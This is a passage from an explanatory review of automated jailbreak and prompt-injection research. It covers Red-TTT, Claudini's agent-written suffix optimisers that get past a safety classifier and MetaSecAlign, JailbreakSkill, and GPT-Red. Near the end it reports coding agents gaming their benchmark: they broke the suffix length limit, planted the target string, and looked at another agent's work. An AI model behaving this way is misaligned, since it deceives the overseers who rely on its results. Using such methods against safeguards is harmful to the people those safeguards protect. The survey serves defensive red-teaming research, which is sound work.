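GPT-Red learns general skills in advance. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead updates an attacker's weights while it is working on a particular request. This changes how likely the attacker is to write each kind of prompt, whereas PAIR only adds the results of earlier attempts to the attacker's history.

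Red-TTT used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the attacker. For each request, the attacker wrote 120 prompts in 15 groups of eight. After each group, Red-TTT scored the target's replies and adjusted a small set of extra weights attached to the attacker. It discarded these weights before the next request. The score gave partial credit, so the attacker could learn even when every prompt in a group had failed.

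An attack needs only one prompt to succeed, so improving the average prompt is less useful than producing a few very good ones. Red-TTT therefore gives most of the credit to the highest scores:

credit for prompt i = exp(β r_i) / Σ_j exp(β r_j) − 1/n

Here r_i is the prompt's score, n is the number of prompts being compared, and β controls how strongly the method favours the best. The first part is the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Positive credit makes a prompt more likely and negative credit makes it less likely. With four invented scores, the effect of β is:

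| Score | Credit when β = 1 | Credit when β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | +0.06 | −0.13 |
| 1.0 | +0.13 | +0.63 |

When β is low, both good prompts become more likely, but when it is high, only the best one does. Red-TTT raises β from round to round, so it first encourages a range of promising prompts and later concentrates on the strongest.

Hu and colleagues compared this with drawing 120 prompts from the same attacker without changing its weights. They call this baseline Best-of-N, but it does not use the random spelling changes in Hughes and colleagues' method. The table shows success rates averaged over three ways of generating the prompts.

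| Target | PAIR | TAP | Repeated sampling | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Across all 12 combinations, the average success rate rose from 55.9% to 72.4%, and Red-TTT did better in every one. An attack counted as a success only if HarmBench's classifier flagged the reply and the reply did not open with a known refusal phrase. The classifier also contributed to the training score, so the attacker might have learned to exploit its errors. When the researchers rescored some replies with a separate judge, Red-TTT still did better.

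The gain depends on several settings. In one configuration, Red-TTT succeeded on 66% of requests and repeated sampling on 49%. Replacing the credit formula with a more standard one and dividing the 120 prompts into 30 groups of four each reduced Red-TTT's rate to 50%. The budget excludes the computation needed to update the weights, although this happens on the attacker's own hardware and adds no queries to the target.

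PAIR and TAP did far worse than repeated sampling here. But in an OpenAI experiment with a stronger, fixed attacker, revising attacks in response to feedback beat the same number of independent attempts. Qwen2.5-7B may be too small to learn much from a long history of failures. The two experiments also used different tasks and targets, so they cannot show whether the attacker's ability explains the difference.

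### Coding agents that write suffix optimisers

GCG's successors were also becoming more automated. *Claudini* (2026), released in March and since revised, used coding agents to design new optimisers. The agent writes a program that searches for suffixes, much as GCG does, and that program, rather than the agent, produces the jailbreak.

The researchers gave the agent more than 30 published methods, their results and a script for testing new ones. In each cycle, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new version of an optimiser, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next version. In most experiments, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6.

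The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its optimisers using one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best earlier method got the model to classify 47.5% of these requests as safe. Two separate runs of the agent produced optimisers that reached 75% and 80%.

The 80% figure is probably a little high, since each run produced 100 versions and the researchers reported the one that did best on the test requests. They also chose the best of the earlier methods, but there were only 33 to choose from. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the gap is more than 30 points and a second run reached 75%. Getting past a safety classifier is also only part of a jailbreak when another model behind it can still refuse.

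In the second experiment, the agent developed optimisers that made three small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these optimisers for prompt injection on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore planted instructions. The best optimiser succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Zou and colleagues had studied transferring suffixes from one model to another, but this experiment transferred the search program, which still needed MetaSecAlign's gradients to find new suffixes.

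Most of the gains came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. To measure how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers repeated the random-string experiment, giving them only GCG to start from. The table gives the lowest loss each agent reached on the training strings.

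| Agent | Started with 33 methods | Started with GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Even in the second column, the agents could search the internet, so the results don't show whether they could invent methods from nothing. Opus 4.6 found another published method there and used it. But the agents did more than tune settings. A standard tuning program, given 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods, only got the loss down to 1.70.

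The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and starting each search from the previous best result. This lowered the loss on the training request but did not help on new ones. GPT-5.5 found that it could put the random target string into the starting suffix, and in another run it looked at a Claude agent's work on the same machines. The researchers excluded or reversed these results, so the loop still needed some human supervision.

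### The two lines meet

Claudini puts a token-level search inside an attack loop. The inner program changes tokens to reduce a loss, as GCG does. In the outer loop, a language model reads the results of the last attempt and writes the next one, as PAIR's attacker does, except that it writes code.

Claudini still treats suffix optimisation and automated attack loops as separate literatures. It compares its optimisers with GCG and methods descended from it, and describes PAIR and TAP as a complementary line of research in which the language model is the attacker. The distinction remains useful because Claudini's optimisers need the target's weights and PAIR does not.

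*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a similar step with black-box attacks. It starts with 16 written procedures for rewording requests, including role play and encoding, and chooses among them with a version of the UCB rule that GPTFuzzer used for templates. A language model then looks for patterns in the failures, revises or combines the procedures, and keeps a new one if it succeeds where the others failed. Revising the procedures raised average success rates by 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. Some of this gain may come from retrying requests that had failed.

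These methods differ in what the loop improves:

| Method | What changes between attempts | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | The prompt | The target's reply and a judge's verdict |
| Red-TTT | The attacker's weights, for one request at a time | A graded score |
| GPT-Red | The attacker's weights during training, then the prompt | Whether the attack achieved its goal |
| JailbreakSkill | A library of written procedures | Patterns in failed attempts |
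| Claudini | The program that searches for suffixes | The loss |

### Does automation favour defenders?

A developer has advantages over an outside attacker because it can train a private attacker with far more computation than most people could afford, use it before releasing a model, and turn each successful attack into training material. OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, and one of its researchers told MIT Technology Review that outsiders could not easily train an equivalent.

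Outsiders may not need an equivalent, though. Hu and colleagues used an attacker with 7 billion parameters, and Hagendorff and colleagues used existing models with no extra training. The code for Red-TTT, JailbreakSkill and Claudini's optimisers is public. Developers have to anticipate many kinds of attack because an attacker needs only one that works. They also cannot fix copies of open models that people have already downloaded, and open models are the ones on which Claudini's optimisers can be used directly.

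Self-play may also miss some attacks. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models, so it may share some blind spots with the models it is meant to protect. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks both to train GPT-5.6 and for much of its testing, so any attack GPT-Red never finds would be missing from both. This is a good reason to keep using human testers, as OpenAI does. The company sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and has it search for variations.

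Outside evidence on GPT-5.6 is limited and mostly concerns other kinds of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's mostly static test in July. That test covered jailbreaks, however, and GPT-Red's training was mainly for prompt injection. Claude Fable 5 had the same result, so the test cannot show that GPT-Red was responsible. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's results looked very promising, but she was commenting on the company's tests and had not run her own.

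*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should withstand attacks designed by coding agents before anyone calls it robust. This test would be harder to pass than unchanged GCG, and cheaper than hiring experts for each defence. It would still be a minimum requirement, because the agents mostly recombined known methods and a person might find an attack they had missed.
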